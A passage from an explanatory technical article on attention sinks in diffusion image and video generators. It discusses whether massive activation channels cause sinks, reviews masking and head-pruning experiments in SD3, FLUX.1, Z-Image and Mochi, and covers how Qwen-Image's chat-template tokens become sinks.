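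Whether a token counts as a sink depends just as much on the threshold. With SD3's 4,429 tokens, a token needs an attention mass of 0.23% to reach 10 times the average, 2.3% to reach 100 times and 22.6% to reach 1,000 times, the threshold that Su and colleagues quote from earlier work. The average maximum passes the first threshold at all three measured layers, the second only at layers 12 and 18, and the third at none. The multiples also depend on image size. A 2048 × 2048 pixel image has 16,384 image tokens, so the same mass of 9.5% would be nearly 1,600 times the average.

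When sinks move between prompts, it matters whether attention is averaged before or after finding the maximum. If a head gives 20% of its attention to one token for half the prompts and to another token for the rest, Wu and Summa would record 20%, because they find the maximum separately each time. Li and colleagues average over prompts first, so κ would be about 10%. Their method could therefore make sink heads look weaker on DPG-Bench, where sink positions vary a lot, although the high correlations suggest that it hardly changes which heads stand out.

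Not every diffusion transformer has strong sinks. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* compares each token's total incoming attention with that of the median token. The largest ratio in a DiT was 3.7, compared with 292 in the vision model DINOv2. Under Wu and Summa's top-k rule, this DiT would still have a sink in every head. The article credits AdaLN-zero with preventing strong sinks, because the residual factors in this model were close to zero and weakened every update. But SD3 and FLUX.1 also use AdaLN-zero and do have strong sinks, so AdaLN-zero alone can't be enough. The original DiT has no text tokens, and the network has to turn every token into a piece of the picture, which may leave fewer tokens available to act as sinks.

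## Do massive channels cause the attention sinks?

In language models, massive activations can create sinks because they occur at only a few tokens. In diffusion transformers, the massive channels are large at every image patch, and a value that all patches share can't by itself make one patch stand out. The channels could still cause sinks in several ways, but no published study of an image generator seems to have removed the massive channels and then measured the sinks, or removed the sinks and then measured the channels.

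### The link in language models

An early feed-forward network writes huge values into the first token's vector, and normalisation then makes that vector nearly the same whatever the text. In the second layer of LLaMA2-7B, Wang and colleagues measured an average vector length of 3.49 before this network and 932.25 after it. Because the normalised vector is nearly constant, so is the key computed from it. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues found that these keys usually vary in only one or two dimensions. Heads whose queries lie close to these keys become sink heads.

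Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested this link in LLaMA3 8B by deleting what the first feed-forward network adds to the opening token. That token normally receives at least 30% of the attention in 85% to 100% of the heads in a layer. After the deletion, no head gave it that much. The deletion also removed any ordinary values the network added to the token, but the result is still good evidence that this trained model's sinks depend on its massive activations.

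A model trained differently can have attention sinks without massive channels. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model that differed only in how they normalise. The sink ratio below measures how common sinks are across heads.

| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual normalisation | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
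| The same, but normalising only queries and keys at the input | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A squashing function instead of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

Larger activations didn't guarantee stronger sinks either. Without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, the largest activation rose to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell to 33.8%.

BERT, an older language model, is a closer parallel to image generators because its tokens can attend in both directions. Su and colleagues report sinks at the markers that open and separate its text, but Wang and colleagues saw no extremely high-norm tokens in BERT-like models. BERT normalises the hidden state itself after every update, which keeps its vectors similar in length.

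Attention sinks may also cause massive activations. According to *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), many tokens attend to a sink during training, so gradients accumulate there, and the network learns massive activations that dampen them. A modification called V-scale greatly reduced the massive activations but kept the sinks. *Mind the Spike* (2026) reports a related result for models that take both images and text. Some image tokens in these models develop massive activations. Blocking their attention to a text token that already had a massive activation suppressed those in the image tokens in 75% to 100% of images.

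In both directions, the explanation concerns a few special tokens. Neither explains a channel that is massive at all 4,096 patches of an image.

### Why a shared value cancels

Suppose a massive channel has the same value at every patch after normalisation. Each patch's key is a fixed linear function of its normalised vector, so the channel adds the same vector k₀ to every key. Call the rest of patch j's key rⱼ:

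kⱼ = k₀ + rⱼ

A query q then gives patch j the score

q·kⱼ = q·k₀ + q·rⱼ

The term q·k₀ is the same for every patch, so it drops out in the softmax (the usual division by √d changes nothing here):

exp(q·k₀ + q·rⱼ) / Σₘ exp(q·k₀ + q·rₘ) = exp(q·rⱼ) / Σₘ exp(q·rₘ)

The term may differ between queries, but it still cancels because each query has its own softmax. The AdaLN shift β cancels in the same way because all patches share it.

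Suppose the ordinary channels of three keys give scores of 1, 2 and 0. The table shows what happens when the massive channel adds different amounts to those scores.

| Added by the massive channel | Total scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 2, 0 | 24.5%, 66.5%, 9.0% |
| 5 to every key | 6, 7, 5 | 24.5%, 66.5%, 9.0% |
| 5 to the third key only | 1, 2, 5 | 1.7%, 4.7%, 93.6% |
| 5, 5 and 5.5 | 6, 7, 5.5 | 23.1%, 62.9%, 14.0% |

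Adding 5 to every key changes nothing, but adding it to only one key turns that key into a sink, as in a language model. In the last row, only the extra 0.5 has an effect.

### Where the cancellation fails

The channel also adds a shared component to the queries, and that component doesn't cancel. Each query can be written as q₀ + p, where q₀ is the shared part. After the cancellation, the score for patch j is q₀·rⱼ + p·rⱼ. The term q₀·rⱼ is the same for every query, so a token whose rⱼ points along q₀ attracts attention from every query. The massive channel can therefore make all the queries attend to the same token, though it doesn't determine which one. β can have the same effect without a massive channel.

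The keys of text and image tokens can also have different shared components, since joint-attention models such as SD3 compute them with separate weights. This difference raises or lowers the scores of all text tokens together relative to those of image tokens. SD3 has 333 text tokens among 4,429. If all scores were otherwise equal, text would receive 7.5% of the attention. Adding 2 to every text score would raise this to 37.5%, but each text token would still get only about 0.1%. Even if text received all the attention, an even split would give each token 0.3%, far below the 9.5% that the top sink receives at layer 12.

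A difference between the streams could therefore help explain why SD3's sinks are text tokens, but something else must determine which text tokens become sinks. The same is true of Qwen-Image. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* reports that, on short prompts, each template token receives on average 6.4 times as much attention from the image as a token of the user's prompt. Both kinds of token belong to the text stream, so an offset between text and image can't produce that gap.

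Massive channels aren't constant across patches, either. Halfway through denoising, channel 810 ranges from 71 to 136 across the patches at block 6 of SD3. Suppose the other channels have a standard deviation of 1. Layer normalisation then divides the patch at 71 by about 2.1 and the patch at 136 by about 3.6. The massive values become roughly 34 and 38, only a tenth apart, but the ordinary channels of the first patch end up 1.7 times as large as those of the second. Normalisation thus turns most of the variation in the massive channel into a difference in the scale of the other channels.

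The remaining tenth could still affect attention. If the channel adds 20 to one patch's score and 22 to another's, the second patch gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much attention, other things being equal. The published measurements cover the channel's size in the hidden state but not its contribution to the scores. This effect can't explain the top sinks in SD3, which are almost never image patches. It is a more plausible explanation in FLUX.1, where many sinks are patches and the massive channels vary more.

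FLUX.1 has two further features that break the cancellation. One is rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position. For one pair of entries, the shared parts of the query at position i and the key at position j then contribute

A · cos(ω(j − i) + φ)

where A is the strength, ω the speed of rotation and φ a fixed angle. Softmax can't remove this term because it depends on j. If the rotation is slow and φ is −90°, the term rises steadily from one side of the picture to the other, so every query favours the same side. With A = 4 and a total rotation of 60° across the picture, a query in the middle would give a patch at the favoured edge about 55 times the weight of one at the opposite edge. Doing this for both rows and columns would favour a corner, which is where Li and colleagues found an image sink in FLUX.1. But neighbouring patches would receive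 almost as much, so a sharp peak at one patch needs a further cause.

The other feature is the normalisation of queries and keys, which rescales each one to a standard length. Suppose the shared part k₀ has length 4, and two patches have remainders at right angles to it, of lengths 3 and 0, so the full keys have lengths 5 and 4. After rescaling to length 1, the shared part has length 0.8 in the first key and 1 in the second. Queries that point along k₀ would therefore give more attention to the patch with the smaller remainder. This resembles a pattern in some vision models, where plain background patches become outliers, but nobody seems to have tested whether the effect occurs in FLUX.1.

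### Sinks and activation sizes in Stable Diffusion 3

The most direct comparison available comes from Wu and Summa, who recorded the largest activations alongside the strength of the sinks in SD3.

| Layer | Largest incoming mass | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.9% | 7–10 |
| 12 | 9.5% | 15–21 |
| 18 | 5.1% | 9–13 |

Both measures rank the three layers in the same order, but this is weak evidence of a link because two unrelated rankings of three layers would agree one time in six.

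The activations in the table also can't be those of the massive channel. Wu and Summa measured the output of the attention part, which is the update to the hidden state. Channel 810 of the hidden state has a value of about 150 at layer 12, so a measurement that included it couldn't peak at 21.

Strong sinks might themselves produce larger outputs. When a head spreads its attention over many tokens, it averages their value vectors, which partly cancel, whereas a head that concentrates on one token outputs almost all of that token's value vector. The largest activation would then be highest where attention is most concentrated, even if massive channels had no effect on attention. This explanation requires the sink's value vector to have an ordinary length, but in language models these vectors are often close to zero.

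The changes during denoising also don't support a simple link in which a larger massive channel means a stronger sink. At layer 12, channel 810 grows as the image gets cleaner, while the largest attention mass falls. This isn't decisive, because normalisation limits the channel to about 39. Under the same assumption about the other channels, a value of 90 already becomes 36, so further growth can add only about 3 after normalisation.

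### Where high norms in registers come from

High-norm tokens are more like the special tokens of language models, because only a few tokens have high norms. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, trained image generators that work directly on pixels, with and without register tokens. All patches had similar norms in the models without registers, but in the models with registers, some of the registers had far higher norms than the patches.

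In blocks 5, 6, 7 and 10 of a 12-block model, the feed-forward part caused most of the growth in the length of the register vectors, by a factor of up to 499 in block 5. The attention part changed their length much less. The jump in LLaMA2-7B also occurs in a feed-forward network.

A feed-forward network processes each token separately, so it produces the large norm from what the token already contains, though attention can supply some of that content beforehand. Wang and colleagues removed all the attention layers from LLaMA2-7B and found that full stops and a few similar tokens still developed very large norms. However, they traced the growth of the first token's norm to a path that involves attention.

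These results don't show that high-norm registers are attention sinks. Starodubcev and colleagues call the highest-norm registers "norm sinks", meaning that they take up vector length. The paper's attention maps show which parts of the image each register attends to, but identifying an attention sink requires measuring how much attention a token receives.

They also found high-norm text tokens in SD3.5, Qwen-Image and Z-Image, where the image tokens had fairly uniform norms. If a few channels account for the high norms, the language-model mechanism could operate within the text stream. Normalisation would make these tokens nearly constant, and heads could use them as sinks. Li and colleagues cite two earlier studies as finding that attention sinks in diffusion models have high norms. That would fit this mechanism, but it wouldn't show that the high norms cause the attention.

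### The missing experiment

Gan et al. and Turri et al. disturbed massive channels and examined the resulting images. Wu and Summa, and Li et al., did the same after suppressing sinks. Measuring attention masses while disturbing the channels would test whether the channels affect the sinks, and measuring channel values while suppressing the sinks would test the reverse.

Zeroing the massive channel would be a poor way to test this, because it would also make SD3's ordinary channels larger after normalisation, perhaps by a factor of 2.5. Queries and keys would both grow, so the part of the attention scores that comes from these channels could become about six times as large. That would make attention much more concentrated and might strengthen or move the sinks, regardless of what the massive channel did before.

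Replacing the channel with its mean over the image patches would avoid most of this. If the cancellation argument holds, SD3's text sinks should barely change. A large change would mean the differences between patches matter. Doing the same in the text stream, one token at a time, would show whether the sinks there depend on massive values, as they do in LLaMA3.

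## What happens when attention sinks are removed?

Stable Diffusion 3 can still generate images that match the prompt after a layer's strongest attention sinks are removed, although the images are visibly different. FLUX.1 also tolerates removal fairly well. Pruning the heads with the strongest sinks harms Z-Image, but a similar operation seems to do no harm in the video generator Mochi. These experiments removed different things, which explains much of the difference in their results.

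### Three ways to remove a sink

A head that gives 60% of its attention to a sink and 40% to other tokens normally outputs 0.6s + 0.4u, where s is the sink's value vector and u is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors.

| Intervention | Output | Effect if s is close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6s + 0.4u | output is 0.4u |
| Mask the sink | u | output becomes 2.5 times as large |
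| Replace its value vector with zeros | 0.4u | no change |
| Prune the head | 0 | the 0.4u is lost |

Masking subtracts a large number from the sink's score before the softmax, which reduces the sink's weight to almost nothing and increases the other weights so that the total is still one. In a milder version, researchers add log η to the score, which multiplies the ratio of the sink's weight to the sum of the other weights by η. Replacing the sink's value vector keeps the weights unchanged and removes only what the sink contributes. Pruning the head also removes everything it collected from ordinary tokens.

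The last column matters because sinks in language models often have value vectors close to zero. A head that puts most of its attention on such a sink outputs very little. Masking the sink forces the head to output more than it normally would, so a bad result wouldn't show that the sink held anything useful.

Masking also leaves the token in the sequence, where other layers can still attend to it.

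### Stable Diffusion 3 still matches the prompt

Wu and Summa generated images for the 553 GenEval prompts with and without masking, using the same random seed for both versions. To mask the top sink, they found the token that received the most attention in each head of layer 12 at every denoising step, and subtracted 10,000 from its score. They also tried masking the top sink in three layers, and the top five sinks in layer 12.

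| Masked in each head | CLIP-T change (95% interval) | HPS-v2 change | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sink, layer 12 | −0.0005 (−0.0017 to 0.0007) | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
| Top sink, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 (−0.0001 to 0.0020) | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
| Top five sinks, layer 12 | +0.0011 (0.0003 to 0.0020) | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

Wu and Summa treated any CLIP-T change within ±0.002, about 0.6% of SD3's normal score of 0.33, as too small to matter. All three results fall within that range. Masking one sink per head didn't measurably change HPS-v2 either. Masking five caused a statistically significant drop of less than 1%.

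Another table in the same paper lists CLIP-T changes of +0.001, +0.001 and −0.001 for these three conditions. The first and third have the opposite sign to the values above, and the paper doesn't explain why. Both sets of values are within the margin, so the main conclusion still holds, but the small "improvement" from masking five sinks shouldn't be treated as real.

An average can also hide occasional failures. Suppose masking made the model draw the wrong object in 2% of images, and each mistake lowered CLIP-T from 0.33 to 0.25. The average would fall by 0.0016, which is inside the margin. GenEval's object detector could catch such mistakes, but Wu and Summa used only GenEval's prompts. They did run a question-answering model on the images, and its score changed by 0.0001, with an interval from −0.0039 to 0.0040.

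It is also unclear whether layer 12 was left without sinks. Wu and Summa report that the largest incoming mass fell from 9.5% to below 0.001%, but the largest mass in a layer can never be smaller than an even share, which is 0.023% in SD3. The second figure must therefore describe only the masked tokens. It confirms that the mask worked, but the heads may have concentrated their attention on another token instead. Even in the three-layer test, the other 21 layers kept their sinks.

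In smaller tests with 32 prompts, Wu and Summa masked sinks during only part of denoising. CLIP-T changed by +0.0006 when they did this at the noisiest steps, −0.0001 in the middle and +0.0002 near the end. So the sinks don't seem essential at the noisy steps, where they are strongest.

They also varied the strength of the mask and replaced value vectors with zeros or averages, again with no clear effect on the scores. However, they describe full masking in this test as a reduction of more than 44,000 times, the figure they give for position 0, the top-left image patch, so the test probably suppressed that patch instead of the strongest sinks. If so, the SD3 results provide little evidence about the effect of replacing a sink's value vector.

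### The picture changes

An LPIPS of 0.189 means the masked model produces a noticeably different image from the same noise. To test whether masking any token would do this, Wu and Summa compared masking sinks with masking random tokens, using a harsher method. They averaged each token's incoming mass over all heads of layer 12, picked the top k tokens and masked them in every head. A head could therefore lose a token that was a sink in other heads but that it used for something else.

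The table shows the results for 64 prompts. The HPS-v2 column gives the change from masking sinks minus the change from masking the same number of random tokens. Wu and Summa don't say outright that the last two columns come from the all-head method, but the layer and the number of prompts match those of that method.

| k | LPIPS, sinks | LPIPS, random | HPS-v2, sinks minus random | CLIP-T change, sinks |
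|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.053 | −0.002 (−0.005 to 0.002) | −0.001 (−0.003 to 0.002) |
| 5 | 0.436 | 0.104 | – | −0.001 (−0.004 to 0.002) |
| 10 | – | – | −0.005 (−0.008 to −0.001) | −0.001 (−0.005 to 0.003) |
| 50 | – | – | −0.020 (−0.026 to −0.013) | −0.002 (−0.008 to 0.004) |

Masking one sink changed the picture more than six times as much as masking one random token. In the sample images, the layout, viewpoint and colours changed, but the requested object remained. Wu and Summa conclude that sinks carry structured information about how the image develops.

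The control is too weak to support that conclusion because it matches the number of tokens masked, not the amount of attention redirected. Masking the top sink can redirect hundreds of times as much attention as masking a random token, so you would expect a bigger change whatever the sink contained. A fairer control would mask enough ordinary tokens to redirect the same amount of attention.

At k = 10 and k = 50, masking sinks lowered HPS-v2 more than masking random tokens. The loss of 0.020 at k = 50 is roughly 7% of a typical score of about 0.3. SD3 has only 333 text tokens and nearly all its top sinks are among them, so masking 50 tokens may well remove words of the prompt. CLIP-T showed no clear drop, but the interval at k = 50 reaches −0.008, four times the margin, so this 64-prompt experiment can't rule out a meaningful loss.

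Masking the strongest text tokens caused most of the visible change. When Wu and Summa masked only text sinks, LPIPS was 0.160, compared with 0.037 when they masked only image sinks. The size of the change also depends on the sampling settings. Masking the usual sinks gave an LPIPS of 0.07 at a classifier-free guidance scale of 3 and 0.31 at a scale of 12.

Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) is a U-Net with separate self-attention and cross-attention. Over 100 prompts, the same masking in one block in the middle of the network changed CLIP-T by +0.0004 for self-attention and −0.0003 for cross-attention, and both intervals included zero. LPIPS was 0.045 and 0.077, respectively. This result extends the finding to an older design, but it isn't a second test on a diffusion transformer.

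### An FID that is hard to believe

Wu and Summa also computed FID between the normal and masked images, instead of comparing either set with real photographs. For context, they measured how much changing ordinary settings affects FID.

| Change to SD3 | FID from the normal images |
|---|---|
| Guidance scale up or down by 1 | 54–58 |
| 5 or 10 fewer denoising steps | 81–109 |
| Different random seeds | 115 |
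| Different scheduler (the rule for taking denoising steps) | 331 |
| Top sink masked, layer 12 | 432 |
| Top sink masked, three layers | 992 |
| Top five sinks masked, layer 12 | 996 |

All three FID values are higher for masking than for a change of scheduler, two of them by a factor of three, although the paper describes the two effects as comparable. The gap would probably be wider with equal sample sizes, because the scheduler values come from only 100 images and small samples inflate FID.

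Values this high normally indicate ruined images. Yet the masked SD3 images had normal preference scores and resembled their originals, with an LPIPS of 0.189 in the mildest condition. Such similar pairs should have a lower FID than images made from different seeds, but theirs was almost four times as high. Installing the masking code without activating it gave pixel-identical images, so installation alone didn't alter them. The FID values deserve little weight until someone reproduces them.

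### Removing fixed positions in FLUX.1 and Infinity-2B

Li and colleagues removed tokens at fixed positions and scored the results with the official GenEval and DPG-Bench procedures. In FLUX.1 they removed the three prominent sinks, which are at text positions 7 and 511 and in the bottom-left corner of the image. In Infinity-2B they removed the first token from a chosen scale onwards.

| Removal | GenEval | DPG-Bench | HPS-v2 | ImageReward |
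|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, none | 67.14 | 83.67 | 29.62 | 0.954 |
| FLUX.1, all steps | 64.81 | 84.19 | 29.46 | 0.964 |
| FLUX.1, noisier half | 65.45 | 83.74 | 29.59 | 0.963 |
| FLUX.1, cleaner half | 64.95 | 83.77 | 29.48 | 0.962 |
| Infinity-2B, none | 64.56 | 81.84 | 29.68 | 0.976 |
| Infinity-2B, from the start | 11.37 | 20.31 | 22.56 | −0.806 |
| Infinity-2B, one scale later | 22.78 | 35.73 | 24.67 | −0.355 |
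| Infinity-2B, two scales later | 53.82 | 65.45 | 28.38 | 0.455 |
| Infinity-2B, three scales later | 62.90 | 73.87 | 29.20 | 0.855 |
| Infinity-2B, seven scales later | 63.35 | 78.23 | 29.58 | 0.973 |

FLUX.1 tolerates the removal, apart from a loss of about two points on GenEval. The loss may occur because position 7 holds a word in longer GenEval prompts, while in short ones it falls at or just after the end. Losing one word would matter less in DPG-Bench's long prompts. Checking whether the errors occur mainly in the longer GenEval prompts would test this explanation.

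The experiment probably also leaves many of FLUX.1's sinks in place, because these three positions are the top sink in fewer than a quarter of the heads.

Infinity-2B collapses if its first token is removed from the start, but removing it after seven scales does little harm. If the token served mainly to absorb spare attention, removing it later should also hurt the model. The pattern fits better with a loss of content, because the first token is the coarsest version of the whole picture and the next scales have almost nothing else to build on.

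Language models show a similar contrast. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues found that masking sinks only slightly degrades models that generate text by diffusion, but does much more harm to models that generate one token at a time.

### Pruning whole heads

Li and colleagues also applied all three interventions to the 50 heads with the strongest sinks in each model. They lowered the sink's score by 10, which would cut a weight of 60% to less than 0.01%. The table gives the average percentage change across GenEval, DPG-Bench, HPS-v2 and ImageReward.

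| Intervention | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the sink's score | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
| Set its value vector to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |
| Prune the head | −4.19% | −2.36% | −6.56% |

In FLUX.1, pruning heads with strong sinks does about six times as much damage as removing only their sinks' values. Most of the damage from pruning must therefore come from losing what these heads gather from other tokens, so a head with a strong sink can still be useful.

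Li and colleagues pruned different groups of heads in Z-Image to find out whether heads with strong sinks matter more than others. The random row is an average of three draws.

| Heads pruned | GenEval | DPG-Bench | HPS-v2 | ImageReward | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18 | 87.41 | 29.28 | 0.948 | – |
| 20 with strongest sinks | 75.42 | 87.21 | 29.24 | 0.919 | −1.12% |
| 50 with strongest sinks | 72.94 | 87.06 | 28.98 | 0.913 | −2.36% |
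| 100 with strongest sinks | 71.44 | 86.87 | 28.69 | 0.810 | −5.84% |
| 50 at random | 74.02 | 86.91 | 29.13 | 0.916 | −1.84% |
| 50 with weakest sinks | 74.32 | 87.02 | 29.07 | 0.921 | −1.60% |

Li and colleagues conclude that sink heads play a more significant role than other heads, but the difference from random pruning is only half a percentage point, and they don't report how much the three random draws varied. On DPG-Bench, pruning the 50 heads with the strongest sinks did slightly less harm than pruning the others. The results support the more modest claim that sink heads are about as useful as any others in Z-Image, which still contradicts the idea that they do nothing.

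### Why Mochi seems to give the opposite answer

*Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The paper found sinks consistently in Mochi, occasionally in HunyuanVideo and never in Wan or CogVideoX. In Mochi, it defined a sink head as one where more than half of the tokens attended heavily to a single position. Skipping all the sink heads, about 4% of the total, preserved video quality, while skipping the same number of random other heads damaged it.

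The length of the sinks' value vectors can explain the difference from Z-Image. Wen and colleagues found that Mochi's sink tokens have much shorter value vectors than other tokens. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and the average of the other value vectors has length 1. Its output then has length at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145, so pruning the head removes little. If the head gives the sink only 40%, its output can be as long as 0.64. The strict criterion used for Mochi selects heads like the first, while a top-50 ranking can include many like the second.

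Li and colleagues don't report the lengths of Z-Image's value vectors or how much attention each pruned head gave to its sink, so this explanation is untested. It has some support from language models that also process video and audio. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* reports that removing heads with similarly strong sinks can have opposite effects on performance. In these models, the sinks' value vectors were short overall but not small in every dimension.

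Another possible explanation is that the sink heads are in late layers. Mochi has 48 layers, and more than 80% of the heads in the last two are sink heads, while the layers before them have few or none. Nearly all the random heads must therefore have come from earlier layers, where damage can spread through more of the model. But being in a late layer doesn't by itself make attention dispensable, since removing the smallest 20% of attention weights in layers 44 and 45, just before the last two, visibly harmed the video.

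The evidence from Mochi is also limited. Wen and colleagues show the comparison on only one prompt, a time-lapse of a flower, and give no scores. Repeating the comparison on many prompts, with random heads drawn from the last few layers, would make the two studies easier to compare.

### First frames as sinks in video

Mochi's sink tokens follow no clear pattern across the picture, but most are in the first compressed frame. Other researchers call this whole frame a sink, because later frames attend to it heavily. *RainFusion2.0* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing attention to the first frame noticeably lowers the quality of several video generators, but gives no figures. Its method speeds up generation by skipping up to 90% of the attention calculations, but always keeps those that involve the first frame. *VMonarch* (2026) uses a faster approximation of attention and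 recalculates the first frame's outputs exactly, because the approximation had damaged that frame.

These results are consistent with those from Mochi. Removing attention to the first frame also removes all the information later frames could get from its content, whereas a Mochi sink is a single token whose value vector has a small norm. The different definitions of a sink also explain how Chen and colleagues could protect a first-frame sink in Wan2.2 even though Wen and colleagues found no sinks in Wan2.1.

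Mochi also concentrates its text attention on one token, the start marker. Wen and colleagues used the flower prompt again, removed the features of all the other text tokens, and got very similar videos. Mochi's text encoder reads in both directions, so its start marker can contain a summary of the prompt, unlike CLIP's.

### Training with weaker sinks

The SD3 result shows that sinks are "not needed" only in the sense that a model trained with them can lose a few during generation without a measurable drop in automatic scores. Wu and Summa didn't test whether sinks help a model learn, and they didn't have people judge the images. The finding also doesn't hold for every model. In Qwen-Image, the template tokens that act as sinks help preserve the object's identity.

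Retraining shows that a generator can work without sinks in at least some layers. Wen and colleagues reset the last four layers of a Mochi variant, froze the others and retrained those four on a large set of videos. The new layers had no visible sinks, and the model tolerated the removal of the smallest 20% of its attention weights, a change that had caused severe damage before the retraining.

In *TSGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained image generators from scratch on 100 million images. One was an ordinary diffusion transformer. Another had gated attention, which multiplies each channel of the attention output by a learned number between 0 and 1, so a head can output very little without sending its attention to a sink. A third version, TSGate, also adjusts the gate according to the noise level.

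All three models were trained on long captions with fixed headings, and in the ordinary model the heading marks became sinks, receiving more than 20 times the average attention. The table shows scores for prompts rewritten in that format and for DPG-Bench's original prompts, which lack the headings.

| Model | GenEval, rewritten | DPG-Bench, rewritten | DPG-Bench, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.786 | 78.6 | 55.5 |
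| Gated attention | 0.786 | 78.3 | 59.0 |
| TSGate | 0.806 | 79.4 | 60.7 |

Gated attention weakened the sinks most, at least in the first layer, and matched the ordinary model on the familiar prompt format. A model can therefore learn to generate images at this level without strong sinks. But TSGate left somewhat stronger sinks than plain gating and scored higher, so weakening sinks as far as possible isn't the best goal. Because gates also change what a network can compute, the better scores on the original prompts may not come from the weaker sinks. When Zhang and colleagues instead added gates partway through training, the model did worse than the ordinary one.

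## Can a sink token carry the meaning of the prompt?

Qwen-Image's strongest attention sinks among the text tokens belong to a fixed chat format that surrounds every user's prompt. These tokens contain almost nothing about the picture when they enter the diffusion transformer. Yet Maohua Li, Qirui Li and colleagues concluded in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (July 2026) that they come to store which object the model is drawing. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who compared FLUX.1, Z-Image and Infinity-2B.) If that conclusion is right, these sinks have a function that the sinks in SD3 don't seem to have, since Wu and Summa could mask those without measurably worsening the match with the prompt.

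### The text around the prompt

Qwen-Image turns prompts into vectors with Qwen2.5-VL, a chat model that accepts both text and images. A chat model expects a conversation, so the software puts the prompt inside a template, which the Qwen Team printed in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). For the prompt "An apple", the full text consists of:

1. a system message that asks for a description of the colours, quantities, shapes and so on, followed by a marker that opens the user's turn
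2. the prompt, "An apple"
3. a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break

The chat model processes all of this, and the software takes the vectors from its last layer, discarding those for everything before the prompt. The diffusion transformer receives the remaining seven text tokens, two from the prompt and five from the template.

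The five template tokens come after the prompt, and the chat model processes text from left to right, so these tokens could contain a summary of the prompt. CLIP's start marker can't, because it comes before the prompt.

### Where the image patches attend

Maohua Li and colleagues measured the share of the image patches' attention that goes to each group of text tokens, averaged over all heads, blocks and sampled denoising steps. The rest goes to other image patches. The last column compares the attention received by an average template token with that received by an average prompt token.

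| Model | Prompts | Prompt tokens | Template tokens | Attention to prompt | Attention to template | Ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | "An apple" | 2 | 5 | 2.0% | 23% | 4.6 |
| Qwen-Image | GenEval | 7.9 | 5 | 4.6% | 19% | 6.4 |
| Qwen-Image | DPG-Bench | 82.1 | 5 | 16.9% | about 7% | 7.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 1,000 Chinese prompts | 60.5 | 5 | 14.9% | 9.2% | 6.2 |
| FLUX.2 | GenEval | 8.1 | 33 | 1.6% | 22% | 3.3 |
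| Krea-2-Turbo | GenEval | 7.9 | 5 | 5.3% | 11% | 3.1 |

On GenEval, each of Qwen-Image's template tokens receives about 3.8% of the patches' attention, which is more than 150 times an even share in a picture with 4,096 patches. The marker that ends the user's turn receives the most. For the prompt "An apple", it receives over 13% at the noisiest step, more than six times as much as the word "apple".

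With long prompts, the prompt as a whole gets more attention than the template, but each template token still gets about seven times as much as a prompt token. A template token's share of attention falls from about 3.8% on GenEval to about 1.4% on DPG-Bench, which has longer prompts, while a prompt token's share falls faster, from 0.6% to 0.2%. So the sink strengthens with prompt length, as Maohua Li and colleagues say, but only relative to the prompt tokens.

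FLUX.2 instead uses a chat model from Mistral and keeps the whole template, including the system message before the prompt. Its sinks are spread over that message. The word "that" is the most-attended text token in 33% of the measured combinations of head, block and step. Like CLIP's start marker, this word comes before the prompt, so FLUX.2's leading sink contains no information about the picture when it enters the diffusion transformer. Krea-2-Turbo uses the same template as Qwen-Image, but its strongest sink is the final line break.

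The pattern also holds in a version of Qwen-Image trained to work in two steps, and in an editing model that takes a photograph and an instruction, where each template token gets 13.8 times as much attention as an instruction token. The newer model in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) uses the Qwen3-VL chat model, as Krea-2-Turbo does, but the template study didn't include it.

The sinks form gradually over the blocks of each pass through the network. In Qwen-Image, template tokens get almost no attention in the first of the 60 blocks. The attention they receive reaches half of its later level at block 11 and peaks around block 20. Maohua Li and colleagues argue that the network must build the sink itself, because an unusually large input vector would have attracted attention from the first block. The vectors could still become large inside the network. Starodubcev and colleagues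 found high-norm tokens in Qwen-Image's text stream and suggested that these tokens act like registers, but didn't identify them as template tokens.

### What the tokens contain at the start

Maohua Li and colleagues tested whether the chat model had already put the prompt's meaning into the template tokens by combining the prompt tokens of one prompt with the template tokens of another. The picture still showed the object from the first prompt, and only details that that prompt didn't specify changed.

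They then averaged each template token's vector over 100 GenEval prompts and used the averages in place of the original vectors in 40 other prompts. This changed the template vectors by 36% of their length but the model's first prediction by only 1.8%. Measured with DINOv3, a vision model, the resulting images had a median similarity of 0.99 to the normal ones and a mean of 0.93, so most images hardly changed and a few changed a lot.

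In some of those few cases, the model drew the wrong number of objects or replaced the object with a portrait of a person, which it also draws when the prompt is empty. Stronger classifier-free guidance mostly restored the right object. The template tokens therefore start with a little information about the prompt, enough to change what the model draws when guidance is weak.

Both tests change only what enters the first block. The template tokens can still pick up information from other tokens later, so neither test measures what those tokens contain halfway through the network.

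### Turning an apple into a banana

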